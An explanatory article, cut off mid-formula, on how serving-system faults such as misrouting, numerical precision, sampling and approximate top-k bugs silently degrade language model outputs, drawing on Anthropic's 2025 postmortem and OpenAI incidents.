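# Inference infrastructure bugs that silently change language model outputs

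## From model weights to a reply: the serving system

In late August 2025, a small number of people who asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, a question in English might have seen the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a faulty configuration on some of its servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely fit the context. Claude's weights, the trained numbers that define the model, had not changed.

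To turn model weights into a reply, a provider needs a serving system, which is all the hardware and software between a user's request and the model's reply. It includes routers, chips, compilers, the code that assembles the prompt and the code that picks each word. A fault in any of these can change what the model writes while every request appears to succeed. Engineers call such a fault a silent error.

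### The path of one request

Suppose someone types "What colour is the sky?" into a chat window. Companies publish little about how their systems process such a message. But vLLM, a popular inference engine (the program that runs the model and generates its output), is open source, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request all the way through it. Other systems differ in detail and sometimes in the order of the early steps.

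A popular model runs as many copies, so a router has to pick one for each request. *Position* (2026), a paper on scheduling for language models, gives the usual rules as "shortest queue" or rotation. vLLM multiplies each copy's waiting requests by four, adds its running requests, and picks the copy with the lowest total. If a router sends the request to a machine with the wrong configuration, the user gets a normal-looking answer from a system meant for a different job.

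The software also has to turn the conversation into a single piece of text, because a chat model only continues a sequence, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains. The software writes out the instructions, the earlier turns and the new question, separated by the markers used in the model's training. These layouts differ between models, and using the wrong one usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", according to an earlier Hugging Face blog post, *Chat Templates* (2023).

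Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A fault here means the model receives something other than what the user typed. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 929 bugs from five engines. One example is a tokenizer in the engine llama.cpp that split strings like "china" incorrectly.

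The numbers then pass through the model's layers, which mostly perform a huge number of multiplications and additions. Large models do not fit on one chip, so Anthropic splits its models over tens of chips or more, which exchange partial results as they go. On each chip, small programs called kernels carry out the operations. A bad kernel puts wrong numbers into one layer, and every later layer calculates from them. A defective chip can do the same. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses "silent data corruption" to mean that a processor produces incorrect results without any indication from the hardware.

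The model's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The engine converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token, a step called sampling. An error in this step can produce a wrong token even when the logits are correct. The engine then adds the token to the text and runs the model again to produce the next one, so a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. This repeats until the model generates an end marker or the text hits a length limit.

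Finally, the engine converts the tokens back into text. A fault here can garble the reply even when the tokens are correct. In another llama.cpp bug collected by Liu and colleagues, Unicode characters displayed correctly on the command line but not in server mode.

### Choosing the next token

The conversion from logits to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If token $i$ has logit $u_i$, its probability is

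$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or provider chooses. A low temperature shifts probability toward the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so engines treat that setting as an instruction to always take the top token.

In this example, the reply so far reads "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The logits below are invented to keep the numbers round, and a real model would score the Thai greeting much lower. The two right-hand columns start from the probabilities at $T = 1$.

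| Next token | Logit | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | Top-k, $k = 2$ | Top-p, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| clear | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| grey | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |
| falling | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| สวัสดี | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$, it keeps "blue" and "clear". Their probabilities add up to 87.1%, so the engine divides each probability by 0.871 to bring the total back to 100%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, "blue" and "clear" are not enough, so the engine also keeps "grey", which brings the total to 95.7%, and rescales all three.

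Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to avoid sampling from what they call the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose combined probability is not negligible. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will contain about five tokens from it. Holtzman and colleagues preferred top-p to top-k because no fixed $k$ suits both a phrase with hundreds of sensible next words and a phrase with only one.

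Anthropic typically sets $p$ to 0.99 or 0.999, which trims only the far end of the tail. (At 0.99, all five tokens in the table would survive.)

Top-k and top-p offer little protection against earlier faults, because both work on whatever scores they get. If a fault raises the logit of the Thai greeting from 0 to 5, the greeting becomes the most likely choice at 63.6%, so both rules keep it. A fault can also remove a likely choice. If the code drops "blue" from the candidates, the probability of "clear" rises from 23.4% to 64.4%, and the resulting sentence still looks plausible to the user.

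### Rounding and batching

Each of these numbers takes up 32 bits in the fp32 format and 16 in bf16. Using bf16 halves the memory and makes computation much faster, but it rounds far more coarsely because it has only 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in fp32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which bf16 rounds to exactly 1. The next value above 1 that bf16 can represent is about 1.008. Near 20 the steps are 0.125 wide, so logits of 20.02 and 20.05 both round to 20 and their tokens tie.

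Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Yuan and colleagues give another example, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.008, the next bf16 value above 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In fp32 both orders give the same result.

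The order of addition changes from one request to the next mostly because of other users' requests. Fetching the weights from memory takes a chip a long time, so engines process many people's requests together in a batch so that each fetch serves all of them. With continuous batching, now the common method, requests join and leave the batch between tokens. Kernels split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the final digits of one person's logits depend on how busy the server is.

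There is some disagreement about this explanation. Yuan and colleagues point to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that thread timing plays no part and that the variation comes from changes in batch size. In its test, repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times gave results that matched to the last bit. Batch size looks like the better explanation for a single server, and it also fits Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which compared different batch sizes, GPU types and GPU counts.

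Even without a bug, rounding can change a model's output more than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 hardware and batch settings, always taking the top token, so in theory every run should have matched. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In a different run, "have" led by 0.01 of a percentage point, and the two answers diverged from that word on. For the worst-affected model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems.

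### Caches, compilers and chips

For every token in a conversation, the model computes vectors called keys and values, which it needs again for each new token. The engine stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. These caches get large. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, gives a figure of 10GB for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens, keeps an index of which blocks belong to which request, and reuses blocks when two prompts begin with the same text. If the index is wrong, the model continues from a damaged context or from another user's context.

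A compiler translates the engineers' general description of the calculation into machine instructions for the chip and rearranges it to run faster. Anthropic uses a compiler called XLA for Google's TPU chips. Part of a TPU works natively in fp32, so XLA may carry out some bf16 operations in the more precise fp32, and its default setting allows this. If two parts of a program compare the same probabilities at different precision, they can pick different tokens as the most probable.

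Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because using three kinds of hardware gives it more capacity in more places. Each kind needs its own optimizations, so every infrastructure change needs checking on all three. The company says it aims for equal quality across them, which is a looser standard than identical output. Identical output would be hard to get. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that even when kernels are designed to give the same results at any batch size, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower, their results still depend on the type of GPU.

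### What counts as a silent error

A silent error is a fault that changes or degrades outputs without a crash, an error message or a failed request. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one in vLLM. The prompt was a word problem about a sandwich order with a 20% fee and a $5 tip. A reference implementation, a slower and trusted version of the same model, correctly answered $29. vLLM got the first three lines of arithmetic right, then added 15 + 15 + 15 and arrived at $100 without raising an error or warning.

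An outage is easier to detect than a silent bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that crashes leave error messages and timeouts catch programs that hang, while silent bugs have no universal test of correctness. A new model version differs from a silent bug because the provider changes the weights on purpose. Users may dislike the result, but the system is working as intended.

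Deliberate cost-saving is harder for users to distinguish from a silent error, because the two may differ only in intent. For example, a provider could store the weights in fewer bits and accept slightly worse answers. Anthropic has responded to this suspicion with a statement that users must take on trust: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

An engineer may choose a fast approximation as a trade-off, knowing that it will misjudge a few very improbable tokens. If the same approximation starts to drop the most probable token, it has become a silent error. Rounding is harder to classify. Gu and colleagues attributed about 19% of the silent errors they studied to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the logic. It seems reasonable to call rounding a fault when it makes answers worse on average, and ordinary variation when it only makes them different.

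Nobody has a good estimate of how common these errors are, partly because researchers use the term "silent error" differently. Liu and colleagues apply it only to hidden internal anomalies, and found 12. They classify wrong outputs as "unexpected output", which covers 121 of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was serving requests. Where the output tokens were wrong, garbled characters were the most common sign, at 36%. Gu and colleagues found that text that looks fine but scores worse on benchmarks was the most common symptom, at 43.8%. That share is probably too high, because their search terms for bug reports included "accuracy". Both collections contain only bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

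Providers have two standard precautions when they change a serving system. In a canary release, they give the new version to a small group of users and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone. In a rollback, they restore the previous version. Both work well for crashes, which show up in the error counts within minutes. Silent errors don't raise those counts, so the new version appears to work and providers have no reason to roll it back until someone looks at the answers.

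## Requests sent to the wrong servers or the wrong model

A request can get a worse answer because it goes to the wrong server, even if there is no error in the calculation. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routers began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of one million tokens, a feature the company had not yet launched. These servers gave worse answers to short requests than the ordinary servers did, but the requests didn't count as failures because they still got answers.

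At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the change had this effect. One guess is that the load balancer treated the two groups of servers as interchangeable. The vLLM rule described earlier, for example, is based only on queues, not on how each copy of the model is configured. If Anthropic's balancer worked similarly and few customers were sending very long prompts, the long-context servers would have had short queues, and the balancer would have evened out the load by sending them ordinary requests that belonged on the other servers.

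The effect on customers depended heavily on where they bought access to Claude. On Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, the misrouting began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, Vertex AI, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests, or fewer than four in a million, between 27 August and 16 September. Two people testing Sonnet 4 on the same day through different services could therefore have disagreed about whether it had got worse.

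Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September that again sent short and long requests to the servers meant for them. By then the error had lasted a month because the company's internal tests had not caught it. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September.

### Sticky routing

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server.

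A provider has a good reason to send each new message in a conversation to the server that answered the last one, because that server may still have the conversation in its key-value cache. Anthropic doesn't say whether this is its reason.

Suppose that each user sends 20 messages and the router makes a fresh choice every time, with a 0.8% chance of picking a bad server. The chance of meeting at least one is

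$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{20} = 1 - 0.992^{20} \approx 0.148$$

or about 15%. Nearly all of these users get exactly one bad reply. With full stickiness, the router's first choice holds for the whole session. Then 0.8% of sessions are bad from beginning to end, and the other 99.2% are fine.

Anthropic described follow-ups as "likely" to stay on the same server, so its system falls somewhere between these two. The middle row below assumes an invented 90% chance that each follow-up stays on the same server, with the router choosing again otherwise.

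| Follow-up messages | Sessions hit, at 0.8% | Bad replies per hit session | Sessions hit, at 16% | Bad replies per hit session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh choice every time | 14.8% | 1.1 of 20 | 96.9% | 3.3 of 20 |
| 90% chance of staying | 2.3% | 7.0 of 20 | 38.2% | 8.4 of 20 |
| Always stay | 0.8% | 20 of 20 | 16% | 20 of 20 |

At a given error rate, the total number of bad replies is the same in every row, but sticky routing concentrates them on fewer people. When each request is routed afresh, many users see one odd answer and probably ignore it. With sticky routing, a few users find the model useless for an entire afternoon, while most of the people they complain to have noticed nothing. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the reports it received as "confusing and contradictory".

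It's hard to tell from the 30% figure alone how sticky the routing was. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of reaching a bad server, a user would have a 30% chance of reaching at least one after about 45 messages. Regular users of a coding tool probably send far more than that in a month, so independent routing should have affected well over 30% of them. That points to strong stickiness, but some Claude Code users were presumably using other models, which would also lower the figure. Anthropic did not publish how many bad replies each user got, which would settle the question and better measure the harm.

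### Why the long-context servers might have done worse

Anthropic has not said why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. The explanation below is a conjecture based on how other models handle long texts.

A model needs some way to represent the order of its tokens. Many current models use rotary position encoding, in which the engine rotates parts of each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position $m$, the $i$-th pair of numbers in the vector turns by an angle $m\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is a fixed speed for that pair. When the model compares tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, the angles differ by

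$$(m - n)\,\theta_i$$

so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. The difficulty is that a model trained on texts of up to, say, 250,000 tokens has never encountered the angles that correspond to longer distances, and it tends to handle them badly.

The simplest remedy is for the engine to divide each position $m$ by $s$, which stretches the window by a factor of $s$. With $s = 4$, two tokens 800,000 positions apart get the angles for a distance of 200,000, which is within the range the model was trained on. But neighbouring tokens get the angles for a quarter of a position, and the model learned how neighbouring words relate from tokens a whole position apart. YaRN reduces this problem by rescaling mainly the slow-turning pairs and leaving the fastest ones unchanged, since the fastest carry most of the information about nearby words.

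Even with YaRN, performance on short texts may still suffer somewhat. Alibaba warns users of its open-weight model Qwen3-Next that the main open-source engines apply the same YaRN factor however long the input is, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". It advises them to turn YaRN on only when they need long contexts, and to match the factor to the length they typically use.

A server configured for a million tokens could apply its position rescaling even to a ten-word question. This would produce what Anthropic described without any change to the model's weights. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because Anthropic hasn't published how Claude encodes positions and the Qwen developers say only that performance might suffer.

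Another possible explanation is that the long-context servers ran a version of the model with different training, as Kellogg presumed in a thread on the postmortem. In that case, the misrouted requests went to different weights, and the fault was closer to serving the wrong model. The servers may also have compressed the key-value cache to save memory, making their answers less accurate at any length. Anthropic's description is compatible with all of these explanations. It gives no measure of how much worse the answers were, so the 16% figure is only the share of requests that were misrouted.

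### Routers that choose between models

Some routers send requests to different models on purpose, which makes a fault harder to recognise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after the Sonnet 4 error began. ChatGPT had previously offered users a long menu of models. According to AINews' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*, GPT-5 came with a router that was supposed to judge whether a question needed a quick or a more thorough answer.

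GPT-5's router broke on launch day. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On Reddit, Altman called the failure a "sev", engineers' slang for a serious incident. Some Reddit users had been describing GPT-5 as worse than GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on.

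Altman didn't say that hard questions went to the quick model, though that is the obvious reading, and he gave no figures for how long the fault lasted or how many requests it affected. Some of the complaints would probably have come anyway. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that OpenAI had spent a long time raising expectations for GPT-5, which makes people more disappointed if the product is more ordinary.

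Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the dividing line that determines which model gets a question. A badly placed boundary is a different problem from the breakdown, because the router works as designed and some people still get a weaker answer than their question needed. A user can't tell the two problems apart from one disappointing reply. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to request longer thinking manually, which would help in both cases.

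Rerouting can reasonably be considered a fault if the provider, looking at the particular request, would not want it to go where it went. Anthropic, for example, never wanted short requests on its long-context servers. By contrast, GitHub, which offers OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to its users, deliberately rerouted traffic on 20 July 2026 because the company supplying the model was returning intermittent errors. GitHub announced the rerouting as it happened in *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), so a developer who saw a change in the answers that day could look up the reason.

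### Flagged requests in Codex

A more contentious kind of rerouting also affected GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 for use in Codex, its coding tool. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that requires extra safeguards under OpenAI's safety policy. According to *Cyber Safety*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking.

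The routing was therefore intended, but the classifiers could be wrong about which requests were dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, or even work unrelated to security. Some mistakes are hard to avoid because the same request can be harmless or malicious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to patch a program or from someone who wants to break into it.

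Mistaken flags can also easily outnumber correct ones, because most requests are not malicious. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 999 innocent requests along with the 100 malicious ones. About 91% of the requests sent to the older model are then innocent. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI said only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

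In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber reported using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February. That afternoon it became much slower and felt very different, so the subscriber turned on detailed logging. The log entry for a reply listed the model as GPT-5.2, with the status "completed" and an empty error field. The software had recorded the switch only in this log, which most people would never check.

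The slowness alone would have proved very little. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy load at launch. The model's name in the log is better evidence because it shows that a switch took place. It doesn't show whether the flag was a mistake, and the subscriber didn't describe the work involved. The subscriber later reported that the problem had apparently returned even after they verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. Other users attributed the flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. In its two explanations, OpenAI mentioned only that it was still calibrating the classifiers.

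OpenAI has also had a much more visible routing fault. According to its status page, it accidentally removed a configuration that some ChatGPT and Codex servers needed to route requests during a routine deployment. Requests to those servers failed until new servers started with the correct configuration. OpenAI called the impact "significant but brief".

The false flags went on for months. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) collected complaints that users had posted up to late April. One user was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and another was reorganising the interface of a video downloader that used the user's own browser cookies. Vaughan mentions "dozens" of cases but links to only four, and the accounts come from the users. Still, an OpenAI collaborator replied to one complaint, saying the report would help tune the classifier, which is at least consistent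 with a real mistake.

A false flag did more damage when OpenAI applied it to a whole account instead of a single request. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to the older model until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. This was deliberate sticky routing. A few bad classifications could deny someone the newer model even for work that no classifier would have flagged. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

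A false flag is a silent error if the user isn't told that the request was rerouted, and that user is likely to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex has got worse. A user who sees a clear notice still has the nuisance of a wrong classification, but knows that a different model is answering and can report the mistake. When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice of rerouting, and the company promised to add notices everywhere within days.

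OpenAI later made the process more visible. According to its help centre, users of certain GPT-5.6 models may see a message that a request needs additional safety checks and will take longer. They can then wait or retry on a faster and possibly less capable model. The original arrangement no longer applies to ChatGPT subscribers, because OpenAI has withdrawn both models from their version of Codex, as users complain in a thread on OpenAI's forum.

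Users still report apparent, unexplained switches. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a user who had set Codex to GPT-5.5 found that OpenAI's usage page attributed most of a month's 8,558 turns to GPT-5.4. In *Three possible bugs*, another user selected the Pro option and seemed to get GPT-5.5 mini. Neither report is confirmed, and both users asked whether what they saw was a fault or normal behaviour. The usage page might be wrong, since a labelling error would produce the same chart as real rerouting.

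## Errors in choosing the next token

The inference engine can pick the wrong token even when a request reaches the right server and the right model. Some bugs cause it to pick tokens that should almost never appear, so the reply usually looks wrong. Others remove the token that should have been most likely, and the reply may still look fine.

### Gibberish from ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing nonsensical answers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimization introduced that day. Some kernels gave incorrect results "when used in certain GPU configurations". OpenAI opened an investigation at 11:40 pm and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. ChatGPT was working normally by 7:14 the next morning.

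In its short write-up, OpenAI says the bug was in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and describes the chosen numbers as "slightly wrong". It's hard to know what this means, because token numbers are arbitrary labels. Choosing token 5,001 instead of token 5,000, for example, would usually produce an unrelated piece of text.

The kernels may instead have computed slightly wrong logits, which the sampling code then processed correctly. If a faulty kernel halved every logit, the effect would be the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. In the five-token example used earlier, the probability of the Thai greeting would rise from 1.2% to 5.8%. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, so their combined probability could grow much more. Each unlikely token sampled would also make the following tokens less predictable, and the reply could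 become incoherent within a few lines. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's mention of GPU configurations suggests how the bug got past testing. Engineers tune kernels for particular chips and ways of dividing work among them, so a kernel can be correct on one setup and wrong on another. OpenAI did not say which configurations were at fault or how many requests they handled.

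### Foreign characters in Claude's answers

The Thai greeting came from a configuration that Anthropic deployed to its own API's TPU servers on 25 August 2025. According to Anthropic, the errors came from an optimization meant to make the model run faster. Other users got Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were not affected.

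The fault lasted until 28 August for Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company identified the issue and rolled back the change on 2 September, but this doesn't explain why the Opus models recovered five days earlier.

Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had got worse for some requests between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August, a period of 56.5 hours. Anthropic attributed this to a new release of its inference software, which it had already withdrawn for Opus 4.1 and was withdrawing for Opus 4. The models and dates match those in the postmortem, so this was very likely the same fault. If so, Anthropic fixed the Opus models by withdrawing the release and only later found that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

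The notice to customers listed "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" but did not mention Thai or Chinese. One bad token can cause symptoms this varied. In a chat, it's an odd word in the middle of a sentence, while in a program it can be a stray bracket that stops the code from running. When Claude calls a tool (asks other software to do something, such as open a file), a bad token can make the request unreadable to that software.

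A Thai word in an English answer is much better evidence of a fault than a syntax error, because models make syntax errors even when the infrastructure works correctly. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These would catch the Thai greeting but not an improbable English word in an English sentence, which the same fault could presumably also have produced.

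### Constrained sampling in Codex

Users of OpenAI's Codex saw a similar symptom that autumn, for a different reason. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by the Codex team, traced answers that changed language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling.

Constrained sampling forces a model's output to follow a fixed format. If a program expects a reply in JSON, a common format for structured data, one missing quotation mark can make the whole reply useless. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow such formats did so only 93% of the time on the company's benchmark, compared with 100% when constrained sampling was added.

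The method works as follows:

1. The engine turns the required format into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which sequences are valid.
2. Before each new token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to list the tokens that may come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and samples from the rest.

The list of valid tokens has to change as the model writes. OpenAI gives the example of a reply that must contain a field called "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not after the model has written `{"val`.

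When the mask works properly, it usually removes very little probability, because a model trained on the format already gives most of its probability to valid tokens. The mask causes problems when it forbids tokens that the model gives high probability. For example, if the forbidden tokens hold 98% of the probability, the engine scales the remaining 2% up to 100%. The reply then contains a token to which the model gave a probability of at most 2%, and the model has to continue from there.

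Tibo says the bug made the sequence of tokens "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. This can happen even if the text looks normal, because there is often more than one way to divide the same text into tokens. For example, OpenAI's list of valid openings for a JSON reply includes both a lone brace and a single token that combines a brace and a quotation mark. A faulty mask could rule out the combined token and force the model to produce the same text as two separate tokens. If the training data nearly always used the combined token, this sequence would be unfamiliar to the model, and its predictions for the next token could be worse. Tibo doesn't give the details of the bug, so this is only one way it could have worked.

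The report's example is an answer about where a program used a particular function. The first three sentences are in English and the last is in Korean. Unlike a Thai greeting dropped into an English answer, the Korean sentence makes sense in context and explains what to change elsewhere in the program if the user removes the function. The model seems to have picked a Korean token and then continued in Korean, as is reasonable once a sentence has started in Korean.

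OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of Codex sessions, and said a fix would reach users within days. It's not clear whether that figure includes sessions in which the bug produced an unusual token but the answer stayed in English. Users would have had little reason to report those.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said that failures with enforced formats are "rarer but more catastrophic", because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. For instance, JSON allows any number of blank spaces between items, so the mask used in constrained sampling would not stop a model from producing them endlessly.

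### The missing favourite

Anthropic's third bug of August 2025 removed the most probable token from consideration. Its origins go back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped this token at a temperature of zero.

Engineers would be most likely to spot a bug that drops the most likely token at temperature zero, where choosing any other token is suspicious. At a temperature of 1, the engine is supposed to pick the second most likely token fairly often, so a single reply can't show whether it did so by chance or because the top token was missing.

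Anthropic added a workaround and left it in place for eight months. A change made on 11 August 2025 included a small program that reproduced the problem and showed its cause. Claude's next-token probabilities were in bf16, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations on them to fp32 to save time, as its `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting permits. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed.

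A made-up example, not Anthropic's code, shows how that can lose a token. It uses logits instead of probabilities to keep the numbers simple. Suppose the best token has a logit of 20.05 and the runner-up has 20.01. In bf16, both round to 20.0. One part of the program finds the highest logit in fp32 and sets the cut-off at 20.05. Another part reads the bf16 copies and keeps every token that reaches the cut-off. It discards the best token because that token's bf16 logit, 20.0, is below the cut-off.

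The runner-up fails too, so this program keeps no tokens. The best token can disappear while others survive only if the program rounds some scores and not others. Suppose it is meant to keep the top two tokens and sets the cut-off at 20.01. If the runner-up's score is in fp32 and the best token's score is in bf16, the runner-up passes with 20.01 and the best token fails with 20.0. Anthropic splits this calculation across many chips, so such a mixture is at least conceivable.

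Losing the best token in a near tie does little harm. With logits of 20.05 and 20.01, the engine would have picked the runner-up 49% of the time anyway. But the best token can fall below its own cut-off even when no other token scores close to it. If the runner-up had a logit of 15, the best token would have a probability of more than 99%, and the first version of the program would still discard it. That version would fail about half the time, whenever rounding lowered the top score. Anthropic's code lost the top token only occasionally, so it must have been less fragile.

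Using bf16 was reasonable in itself. Ho (2025), in *Control MXU Floating Point Precision*, a tutorial on programming TPUs, explains that researchers found neural networks could train at lower precision than fp32 with no noticeable loss of accuracy, as long as they kept fp32's range of very large and very small numbers. bf16 was designed around that finding. But rounding errors matter more in a comparison with a cut-off than in a large sum, because even a tiny error can reverse the result of the comparison.

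Anthropic concluded that the behaviour it had been working around since December was what the XLA compiler's setting was supposed to allow. The fault came from combining a permitted conversion with sampling code that relied on two numbers being identical.

### A fix that exposed another bug

Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code in late August, probably on 26 August. The postmortem's summary of the bug gives the date as 25 August, but its detailed account gives 26 August. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), also dates the start of the problem to 26 August.

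The rewrite was meant to fix the precision mismatch and improve the handling of probabilities right at the top-p threshold. Low precision can also change the threshold itself. The largest bf16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999, the higher of Anthropic's usual thresholds, would round to exactly 1, and top-p would no longer exclude any tokens. The company hasn't said whether it had this problem.

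Anthropic also removed the workaround, because the cause of the December bug was now known and apparently fixed. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug with much the same symptom. This bug was in approximate top-k, a fast operation that Anthropic used to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results that could omit the most probable token.

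Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain how the workaround hid the top-k bug. The simplest guess is that it restored the top token whenever that token went missing, for any reason. But Anthropic describes the workaround as a patch for temperature zero. If it did nothing at other temperatures, the bug should have affected ordinary requests before August too, unless the rewrite also changed how the code used the operation.

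When the bug dropped the most likely token, the damage depended on how much probability the model had given it. Suppose a sentence about the Statue of Liberty has reached the word "New", and the model gives "York" a probability of 99%. Without "York", every remaining token becomes a hundred times more likely, and the reply may continue with "Jersey" or something stranger. Where ten different words would do, nobody would notice the loss of one. The bug would therefore have done the most harm where one token had nearly all the probability, such as in a name, a digit in a calculation or a closing bracket in code, and possibly at the first word of a refusal.

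### How approximate top-k works

Top-p requires finding the most probable tokens in a vocabulary that may have 100,000 or more. Sorting the whole vocabulary for every token of every reply is slow, particularly on a TPU. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) note in *Faster Approx. Top-K* that more than 95% of a TPU's computing power is in units that can only multiply matrices. Comparing and sorting numbers has to use the rest.

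One example involved finding the largest 2% of the values inside one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. An exact search took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the values on a TPU, and 4.8 times as long on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Choosing the next token requires searching far fewer values, but the example shows why engineers look for shortcuts.

The shortcut Anthropic used comes from *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper on searching large databases for similar items. The program first divides the scores into bins and keeps only the highest score in each bin. It then sorts the remaining scores and returns the top $K$. The first step needs just three simple operations per score. Chern and colleagues calculate that, in a typical search, a TPU v4 chip can perform four per score before they slow down the matrix multiplication.

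The method makes a mistake when two of the true top $K$ fall into the same bin, because it keeps only the higher one. Samaga and colleagues illustrate this with twenty balls of different sizes in four bins. The program has to find the three largest, but two of them are in the same bin, so it returns one wrong ball.

More bins make such collisions rarer. Take any one of the top $K$ tokens. If there are $L$ bins and tokens fall into them at random, each of the other $K-1$ tokens misses its bin with probability $(L-1)/L$. The chance that it has the bin to itself is therefore

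$$\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{K-1}$$

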